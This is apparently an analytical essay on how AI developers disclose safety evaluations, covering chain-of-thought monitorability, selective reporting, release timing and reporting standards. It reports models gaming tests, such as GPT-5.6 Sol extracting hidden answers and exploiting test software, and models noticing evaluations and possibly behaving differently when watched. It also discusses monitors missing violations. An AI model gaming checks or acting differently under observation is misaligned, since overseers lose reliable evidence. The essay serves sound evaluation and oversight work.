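Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame reports an AISI test in which OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. According to Exame, OpenAI's card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, so it would be wrong to generalise from it. AISI suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots. A monitor may also accept a bad excuse if the model argues for it well. Davies and Bearman want developers to include a scenario with biased reasoning when they measure uplift.

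Publishing bad results didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, and Davies and Bearman accept that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI writes that it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It gives no figure for the limit in that passage, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a later model had crossed it.

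### Would publishing a score invite developers to train towards it?

A developer with a poor score could improve it in several ways, some of which would make the score less informative. The easiest is to choose a test setting that favors the model. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so a developer could test its model at the highest reasoning effort and sell it mainly at a lower one. Developers should report results at the setting most customers use.

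A developer could also train the model on the published tests or on very similar tasks. The model might then learn to confess to cheating on impossible coding tasks without becoming more open about anything else. To reduce this risk, Davies and Bearman specify what developers should report but let them choose the tests. They also ask for several indicators, because manipulating one may make it inconsistent with the others. But a developer that chooses its own tests could pick those on which its model looks best. Outsiders also can't compare companies that use different tests, which is one of Davies and Bearman's own complaints about current reporting.

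Training for monitorability can make a model's reasoning more useful to monitors. Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that helps to predict their output, and report that this also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning traces had not been damaged beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to use monitorability scores when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. Choosing between a few finished designs optimises for a score much less than rewarding a model for it thousands of times, but a developer that repeats the choice often enough will still favour designs that happen to suit the test. Developers should disclose whether they used a published test to reward models or to choose between designs.

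Held-out tests, which the developer can't see, would help distinguish real improvement from training to the test. Suppose Corvid-2's score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 on public tests after Larkfield changes its training. If an outside tester sees a similar rise on private tests, the traces have probably become more informative in general. If the private score stays at 0.60, Larkfield has mostly improved its performance on the public tests. The tester has to keep the tasks secret and avoid giving Larkfield detailed results after every attempt, or Larkfield could gradually fit its training to the private tests too.

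OpenAI published the datasets and code for some of its tests so that others could use them, and added results to the system cards of older models, including o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the public tests to compare a model called Beam with an open model of similar size, and finds the two equal on the process tests. OpenAI withheld its other tests because they rely on private or restricted data. Those tests are hidden only from other developers, so someone outside OpenAI has to write and run private tests for OpenAI's own models, and needs the raw traces to do it.

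Even a secret test can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Exame describes an OpenAI study of six models. The models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes from real use that OpenAI analysed. A model's reasoning in a test may therefore be a poor guide to its reasoning in real use. Outside testers should also read a sample of traces from real use, with users' private information removed, and compare them with the traces from tests.

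### The industry's recommendation

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, once standard evaluations exist, developers should run them on their models and report the results in model cards "as appropriate". Both conditions let developers withhold results. Companies still use different tests, so a developer could say that no standard exists yet. A developer could also cite "as appropriate" to withhold a result that looks bad, not just one that would help attackers. OpenAI reported Astra's decline, but it could have left it out and still followed the recommendation.

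Like Korbak and colleagues, the Forum worries about pressure to clean up published reasoning, and it declines to recommend that developers publish the traces. Davies and Bearman's proposal is compatible with this because it gives the raw traces only to qualified outsiders. A firmer commitment would replace "as appropriate" with a promise to publish the same tests for every new model, at the same settings as for the previous model, and to name any test the developer leaves out and explain why.

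## Choosing which evaluations to publish, and when

A developer can mislead readers even if every result it publishes is accurate, because it may not say which other tests it ran. Readers need to know about omitted tests of dangerous capabilities as much as about omitted monitorability scores.

### Twelve tests, eight results

Suppose Larkfield ran twelve tests on Corvid-2 in the three risk areas named in its disclosure. For each test, it had set an alert line, a score at which its safety framework requires a closer investigation before anyone may call the risk low. Larkfield publishes eight of the results, all of them correct and below their alert lines.

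| Risk | Tests run | Published, all below the alert line | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 4 | 3 | Working out why lab experiments failed: 58%, alert line 55% |
| Cyber | 5 | 4 | Attacking a simulated company network: 71%, alert line 60% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 | Completing a long research project: no valid result, because the software crashed. Copying itself to a new server: 12%, alert line 40% |

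A reader who saw only the eight published results would conclude that no area needs a closer look, but with all twelve, Larkfield's own rule requires an investigation of both biological and cyber risk. The conclusion about autonomy depends on two valid tests, neither of which measured long research work. Larkfield wasn't simply hiding bad news, since it also left out a reassuring result on self-copying.

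Larkfield may have had good reasons for leaving out the two high scores. Perhaps the answers to some of the network tasks were online, and the grader for the lab questions accepted vague answers. But people look hardest for faults in results that surprise them. If Larkfield checked only the tests with alarming scores, it would have missed any faults that made the other scores too low, such as a broken tool in another cyber test. It could then have a good reason for each omission and still publish a set of results that makes the model look safer than it is.

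A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this can matter. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of reaching the alert line on each test, a safe model has a 2% chance, and the tests are independent. If Larkfield chooses eight tests in advance and publishes all of them, the chance that all eight results are below the line is

safe model: 0.98⁸ ≈ 85%

dangerous model: 0.7⁸ ≈ 6%

A reader who started out undecided between the two should now be 94% confident that the model is safe. If Larkfield instead runs twelve tests and picks eight with low scores, it can do so as long as no more than four tests reach the line. This is almost certain with the safe model, but it also happens 72% of the time with the dangerous one. The same eight results should then leave the reader only 58% confident.

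Real tests aren't independent, because a model that is good at one cyber task is usually good at others. This limits how much a developer can skew the published results by choosing which tests to report. But a reader can't correct for that choice without knowing how many tests the developer ran.

### A list written before the results

Larkfield could have avoided the problem by writing a full list of its tests before running any of them on Corvid-2, and publishing the list with the results. Each entry should name the risk, the threshold the test informs, the score that would raise an alert and the version of the model to be tested. After testing, Larkfield should add the result or explain why it dropped the test, and say whether its staff had already seen the score when they decided. An invented entry might read:

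> **Attack on a simulated company network.** We use this test to inform our cyber threshold, and on 12 January we set its alert line at 60%. On 11 February the release version solved 71 of 100 tasks. After seeing this score, we found answers to 30 of the tasks online. The model solved 44 of the other 70, or 63%, which is still above the line. We then checked our other four cyber tests for online answers and found none.

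Larkfield's reason for distrusting the score was true, but it didn't account for the result. Nobody outside the company could have found this out without the entry.

Some companies already disclose parts of such a list. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of seven experts grade nine AI companies, gives several examples. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and explained that they require internet access. Anthropic ran task-based tests of AI research on Claude Opus 4.7 but said that they did not determine its decision about the relevant threshold.

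Other tests have disappeared from model cards with less explanation. An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic lists these trials as part of its general process and ran them for Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial by OpenAI since the card for GPT-5. There may be good reasons, since such trials are slow and Opus 4.7 was similar to its predecessor in many ways. But readers have to compare several models' cards to notice that a type of test is missing, whereas a list of dropped tests would show this directly.

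A strict list could also do harm if it stopped developers from improving their tests. Anthropic's latest models solve nearly all of its older hacking puzzles, so it now learns little from them. In a 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it considered a stronger test (Anthropic, 2026). It conceded that the policy could be read as requiring it to update the policy before making such a change. Developers should be free to add, replace and drop tests, as long as they date each change so that readers can see which ones came after the results.

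In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying it wanted the threshold to track the danger better. Because the company publishes old versions of the policy and a log of changes, readers can see which threshold applied when it tested a particular model.

A developer could still get around the list by trying many tests on an early version of a model and listing only those with favorable results. The list should therefore include tests on earlier versions, and an outside reviewer should receive a dated copy before the first run. If the name of a test would help an attacker, the public copy can give only the area of risk.

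Even a complete list of tests doesn't reveal the risks a developer never tested for. One member of the Future of Life Institute's panel complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to assess. Developers should also list the risks they considered but did not test for, and explain why they left each one out.

### What each company covers

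The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on one flagship model from each company. In the table below, "verdict" means the company stated whether the model had reached a threshold, or assigned it a risk level.

| Risk | Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark | xAI, Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tests and verdict | Tests and verdict | Tests and verdict | Tests and verdict | Tests only |
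| Cyber | Tests only | Tests and verdict | Tests and verdict | Tests and verdict | Tests only |
| Automated AI research | Tests and verdict | Tests and verdict | Tests and verdict | Tests and verdict | None found |
| Deception and misalignment | Tests and verdict | Tests, no formal threshold | Tests and verdict | Tests, same verdict as for AI research | Tests only |
| Manipulation | Tests only | None found | Tests and verdict | None found | Same tests as for deception |

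The other four companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, had published almost nothing on these risks for the models assessed. Z.ai reported a score of 43.2% on a public test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented it as a measure of ability, not risk.

Two of the experts judged OpenAI's coverage the broadest, even though the evidence contains nothing from OpenAI on manipulation. OpenAI may not have tested GPT-5.5 for manipulation, or it may have done so and left out the results. The Future of Life Institute has to accept company documents without verifying them, so its comparison can't show whether any company with missing results didn't run the tests or didn't report them.

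The comparison also depends on the categories. Meta's tests of whether Muse Spark could help with social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) appear under cyber risk. "Tests only" covers very different amounts of work. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on more than 1,500 tasks that involve reproducing known software vulnerabilities, while xAI reported two cyber benchmarks for Grok 4.1.

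A verdict can be informative even when it isn't reassuring. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyber risk but not the higher level that counts as critical under its framework. Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as "high" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Larkfield could have published its two high scores in the same way and explained what it did next.

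Several models in the table are no longer their makers' newest. xAI has also published a card for Grok 4.20, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models since June. Someone judging a newer model would need to fill in the same rows from that model's card.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison is useful mainly as history. Meta's model then was Llama 4 Maverick, whose card had about one page on severe risks, with no numerical results and nothing on AI research or misalignment. For Muse Spark, Meta wrote more than 50 pages on these subjects. xAI had published no safety evaluations with Grok 3, so its thin coverage of Grok 4.1 is still an improvement. The 2025 comparison has no entry for DeepSeek under any of the severe risks, and the 2026 index also found nothing.

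### Publishing on the day of release

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing its safety results, it called the release a "preview" and said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models became generally available. That label let Google postpone disclosure while people were already using the model. A commitment to publish at release should therefore cover previews and any other release that gives people outside the company access.

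OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1. A developer may reasonably think that a smaller model doesn't need a full set of new tests, and it can explain this in a short card that names the earlier model whose results it relies on and gives the evidence that the new one is no more dangerous. Without a card, outsiders can't tell whether the company decided that old tests were enough, ran new ones and withheld the results, or never considered whether new ones were needed.

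Publishing a card at release is now much better established for flagship models, and California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk no later than deployment. The 2026 index also records whether a company tested the version it released. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the version that went through the final round of tests. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round, but described the changes. Google's card for that model still refers readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details of the evaluations, so they have to work out which ones apply to the newer model. The index assesses only flagships, so it can't show whether companies still release lesser models without a card.

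### Does a release deadline make disclosure worse?

Companies are usually in a hurry just before they release a model. If a document has to be ready before the release, managers will press staff to finish it on time even if the quality suffers, and safety researchers may have to drop more useful work. Haste could explain why OpenAI had to correct scores in its card for GPT-6 Astra, although careful authors make such mistakes too.

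A fixed schedule doesn't remove the pressure to rush evaluations. Anthropic's policy once required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. It said the extra days had allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A deadline that isn't tied to a product launch should still do less damage, because missing it doesn't delay sales, though a company may also find it easier to miss for that reason.

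The more serious problem with release deadlines is that much of the danger may come before release. A company's own staff may use a model for months before then. During that time the model could sabotage research or help build its successor, and thieves could steal its weights. If safety paperwork is due only at release, people in the company may also start to treat unreleased models as harmless. A release deadline also never applies to a model that the company never releases, and a demanding assessment at release could give the company another reason not to release its best model.

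One argument for deadlines tied to a model's release is that outsiders can see when a company has missed one, because they know the day a product becomes available but usually not the day staff began to use it. Customers also need to know about a model when they start using it, not at the end of the quarter. Developers already publish cards at release, and it might be hard to persuade them to adopt a completely different process.

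A schedule without a release deadline would also mean relying on evidence about an older model for some time after each release. This is reasonable if models improve slowly and safeguards have enough margin to cover the models a company could plausibly train in the next six months. If progress speeds up, for instance because AI systems do more of the research, reports have to come more often. A good arrangement probably needs both a short card at release and a longer scheduled report that also covers unreleased models.

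### Anthropic's scheduled reports

Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, separate from the cards that accompany each release. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. These include, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

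The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis between reports when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model meets that description.

Anthropic has published these documents, including two that came before the policy took effect on 24 February 2026:

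| Published | Document | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (date finalised) | Report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Pilot |
| 10 February 2026 | Report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Promise made at the launch of Opus 4.5 |
| February 2026 | First risk report under the new policy | Schedule |
| April 2026 | Update on Claude Mythos Preview | New model |
| 14 August 2026 | Second risk report | Schedule |

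Anthropic published the two scheduled reports a little under six months apart, so it met its commitment to publish every three to six months but used nearly all the time allowed. One interval is not enough to establish a pattern. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the first version of the policy to include risk reports, describes the same interval, so Anthropic has not relaxed it in the four revisions since.

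Anthropic's reports have become more current. Anthropic (2025) stopped gathering evidence for its pilot report on 20 August and finalised it on 26 October, 67 days later. For the August 2026 report the gap was 30 days, the most the policy allows. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

#### Finding out about Model 2

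The August report is the best evidence so far for scheduled disclosure, because in it Anthropic described a model that a release card would never have covered. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the model, Model 2, is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had no plans to release it. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests several possible good reasons to keep Model 2 internal, for example that it is specialised for internal tasks or too dangerous to release.

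Anthropic also disclosed a failure that was unrelated to a new model, so no release would have prompted the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic's August report came about four months after the problem ended, which is a long delay if other companies might be making the same mistake.

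#### Who starts the clock

The weakest part of Anthropic's promise on internal models is that the 30 days begin when Anthropic itself decides that a model's risks are "significantly" greater, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. If Anthropic began using a model widely just after one coverage date and took months to decide, about seven months could pass before the model appeared in a scheduled report. Nothing here suggests this happened with Model 2, but to check, outsiders would need to know when staff began using the model widely and when Anthropic made its decision.

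A similar dispute arose over Mythos Preview. On 7 April, Anthropic announced access for 40 additional organisations and said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. gentic.news summarises an analysis according to which the earlier access was also a public deployment, so Anthropic published its discussion of the risks too late. The accusation is weakly sourced, but it is unclear whether access for a few chosen companies counts as public, and Anthropic could reasonably answer that it doesn't. In May, Anthropic refined the rules for analyses between reports. A developer can avoid such disputes by counting the publication deadline from the day anyone outside the company, other than testers, gets access.

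### Before staff use the model

Publishing before internal use would give the earliest warning, but it is the least practical of the three options. Staff often try out versions of a model while it is still in training, so there may be no clear first day of internal use. The pressure to rush evaluations would be worse than at release because waiting for them would hold up the company's own research. Competitors would also learn about unannounced models, which companies would strongly resist.

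These objections apply much less to testing a model before internal use and publishing the results later. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed when its external testing took place relative to internal use, so the others may do no better. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before broad use begins. A company could do this and send the results privately to an outside reviewer, who would then know about the model even if the public did not.

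For Larkfield, a workable timetable would start each deadline with an event that has a date, so that its reviewer can check whether it kept to them:

| Event | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|
| Before more than 50 employees can use a new model | Runs the tests on its list for internal risks and sends all the results to the Tern Institute |
| On the day anyone outside the company gets access, including to a preview | Publishes a card with the full list of tests, the results and any tests still unfinished |
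| Within 30 days of wide internal use, if any result is above its alert line | Publishes a short analysis, even if it doesn't plan to release the model |
| Every three months | Publishes a report on all its models, with the date on which wide internal use of each one began |

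## Reporting an evaluation result so that outsiders can use it

Outsiders also need enough detail about each test to interpret its result. In its first disclosure, Larkfield gave only one score, 41% on its hardest cyber evaluation, and said this was below the 50% threshold in its safety framework. The table reports the same hypothetical result in full.

| What to report | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
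| Model version | The release version of Corvid-2, tested from 12 to 14 February. |
| Safeguards | Off. With safeguards on, the model refused 46 of the 50 tasks. |
| Elicitation | The model had a command line and standard hacking tools, and could use up to 5 million tokens per attempt. We doubled the limit on ten tasks it had failed, and it solved two of them. |
| Tasks and attempts | 50 tasks, with four attempts at each. |
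| Score | 82 of 200 attempts succeeded (41%). The model solved 28 tasks (56%) at least once. |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 29–53%, calculated from the differences between tasks. |
| Human baseline | Eight professional security testers tried ten tasks each, with up to six hours per task and no AI tools. They succeeded in 28 of 80 tries (35%). |
| Scoring rule | An attempt succeeds if the model retrieves a secret code from the target machine. In six attempts it got the code through a fault in our test software. We counted these as failures. Counting them as successes would give 44%. |
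| Overlap with training data | We found no answers online or in the training data, but three tasks closely resemble published exercises. Without them the score is 37%. |
| Signs of test awareness | The model wrote in 31% of attempts that it might be in a test. Its success rate was about the same in the other attempts. |
| Result that would have changed the decision | We would have delayed the release if the average had been 50% or more. We set this rule on 12 January, before the first run. |

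Larkfield's claim to be below the threshold is still true but now much less reassuring. The threshold applies to the average attempt, while an attacker who can try four times would care more about the 56%. The interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, also extends above 50%.

Larkfield would have been wrong to treat all 200 attempts as independent, which would have produced a narrower interval of 34–48%. The model solves some tasks every time and others never, so four attempts at one task reveal little about how it would do on another.

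### Three successes in ten attempts

Repeating realistic cyber tests takes a lot of compute. In the simulated networks described in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, a 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. These results are too uncertain to show that Mythos Preview is twice as good at this attack.

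| Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21–40% |
| 60 of 100 | 50–70% |

The interval for 3 of 10 runs from the success rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more successes to the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. With ten attempts each, the two models' intervals mostly overlap. If the models were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. With 100 attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would not overlap.

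UK AISI had other evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually strong, since it was the first model to complete a second simulation. But small changes in the number of successes deserve little attention. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute had earlier reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5 on the first simulation, and one extra success could easily be due to chance.

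A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can fail and try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a chance of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. At the bottom of the interval, the chance is still about half. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, whereas in a real attack somebody might notice the first failure.

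A model's name isn't enough to identify the version tested. UK AISI tested two versions of a model that Anthropic called Mythos Preview, and the newer one did better. Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. In a separate set of shorter tasks, UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers removed the limit.

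The institute also gives a good example of a result stated with its limits. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds at 80% of cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, and adds that this estimate applies only to a budget of 2.5 million tokens and to tasks like those in its test. The statement should also mention that the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

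### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

An interval like those above covers only the uncertainty from a limited number of tasks and attempts, not doubt about the scoring rule, which can matter far more. METR found this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can run.

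METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
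| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats in five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the testers exclude the attempts where it cheated (three of the remaining five), and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first rule suggests a time horizon below 20 hours, and the other two suggest a longer one.

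None of these rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for skill at finding exploits, but exploiting a flaw in METR's test software wouldn't help the model with a real research project. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

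The rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement and did not base its conclusion about risk on them. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. Readers who know this can avoid treating 11.3 hours as the evidence for that judgement. They would also need to know what evidence would have led METR to the opposite conclusion.

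A developer in METR's position should publish the number of cheating attempts and the score under each rule. It should also include the instructions it gave the model, since METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

METR also observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that does this may look for faults in the test, as Sol did, or it may behave better or perform worse because it thinks it is being watched. Larkfield's table compares scores between attempts with and without signs of test awareness. This is a weak check, because a model can notice a test without writing that it has, but it is better than not addressing test awareness at all.

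### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can see, do and remember. Its effect is easiest to see in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the same games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and shortens long histories using a method called compaction.

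| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are Astra's best results with each harness, so they differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. At the same effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at high. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result.

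OpenAI had explained much of this effect five weeks before it released Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

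ARC Prize defends both harnesses. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends the second, which is closer to how customers use its models but also gives them better scores. In tests of dangerous capabilities, developers have the opposite incentive, because a poor harness makes a model look safer. For these tests, developers should therefore use the strongest set-up they can build, as a capable attacker would, and describe it in their report.

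Comparing results across the two harnesses causes problems. OpenAI announced Astra with a score of 99.9%, which people widely compared with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score rather than nearly thirteen.

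Even the human baseline depends on how it is measured. ARC Prize states that people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Both can be true because the score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize takes its baseline for each level from the median player among those who completed that level, which leaves out anyone who gave up. Readers therefore learn very little from a score described only as "below human level".

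### Published reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, already covers most of Larkfield's table. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how its designers built and graded it, how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, the model's performance, the human baseline and how the developer interpreted the results. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues revised the standard after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

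STREAM's criteria on interpretation are its most demanding. A developer has to state which results would have changed its conclusion and whether it recorded this in advance. It also has to state how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about them. STREAM has no criterion on overlap with training data or on signs of test awareness, so a developer that follows it should also report on both.

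Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly or fully met the criterion, so developers could improve their reports a lot just by copying each other's reporting practices. But none of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have changed the conclusion. The reports date from spring 2025, so these findings may not apply to newer ones.

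A test's answer format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to pick one correct answer, so its report showed no improvement in virology. The test's designers later used the harder format they recommend, in which a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

The format also affects comparisons with people. Reed and colleagues add human scores to make Google's results easier to interpret, but note that the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one. The comparison therefore exaggerates how well Gemini did against the experts on that test.

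Developers may object that they weigh all the evidence together and can't say in advance which scores would change their minds. Reed and colleagues accept that fixed rules may be premature, and suggest that developers instead publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk. Developers could revise their interpretation later if they explained why. This seems a modest request, because readers have little reason to be reassured by a result if the company can't describe one that would have worried it.

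STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. Readers could at least see that the test was bad. They also need to know about the people who ran it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about this. An audit card is a structured account of who ran an evaluation, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The evaluators should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

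Staufer and colleagues took 20 reports that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025 and scored each from 0 to 2 on each of these points. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on stating limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They averaged only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. Most readers of these reports could therefore learn what the evaluators had tested, but not whether they had enough time and access or a financial reason to be lenient.

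Governments are also working on common methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that wants internationally recognized evaluation approaches.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A wider comparison of companies finds the same weakness in how they report evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about training data, computing, models, and how people use them. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, but gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. They then discussed the scores with the companies, which could clarify or add to their disclosures.

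The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group with an average of 36.

The scores behind the 18-point fall come from different versions of the test and different groups of companies. In 2025, Wan and colleagues made significant changes to the indicators, for example by adding more on how developers acquire data, and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Among companies in both editions, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. The new indicators affect these scores too, so part of each drop may reflect a harder test.

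Companies that stopped publishing something they had published before are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The index therefore describes transparency in 2025 better than it measures the change since 2024.

Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluation results but often say little about their methods and give too little detail for others to reproduce the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which makes high scores hard to interpret because a model may have learned the answers in training.

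Developers can't always determine the overlap exactly, since a model may have seen a paraphrase or a very similar problem. Private tasks help, as they do in tests of monitorability. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, regularly compares models' scores on shared tasks with their scores on tasks it has never shown anyone. It also puts unique strings of text in its tests so it can find leaked copies.

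### Withholding dangerous details

A full report on a biological or cyber test could help attackers. It might include working instructions in the answers, describe a method for getting past safeguards, or reveal which step in making a weapon the model does best. This is a serious objection to publishing everything, but most of Larkfield's table, including the number of attempts, the model version and the interval, contains nothing an attacker could use.

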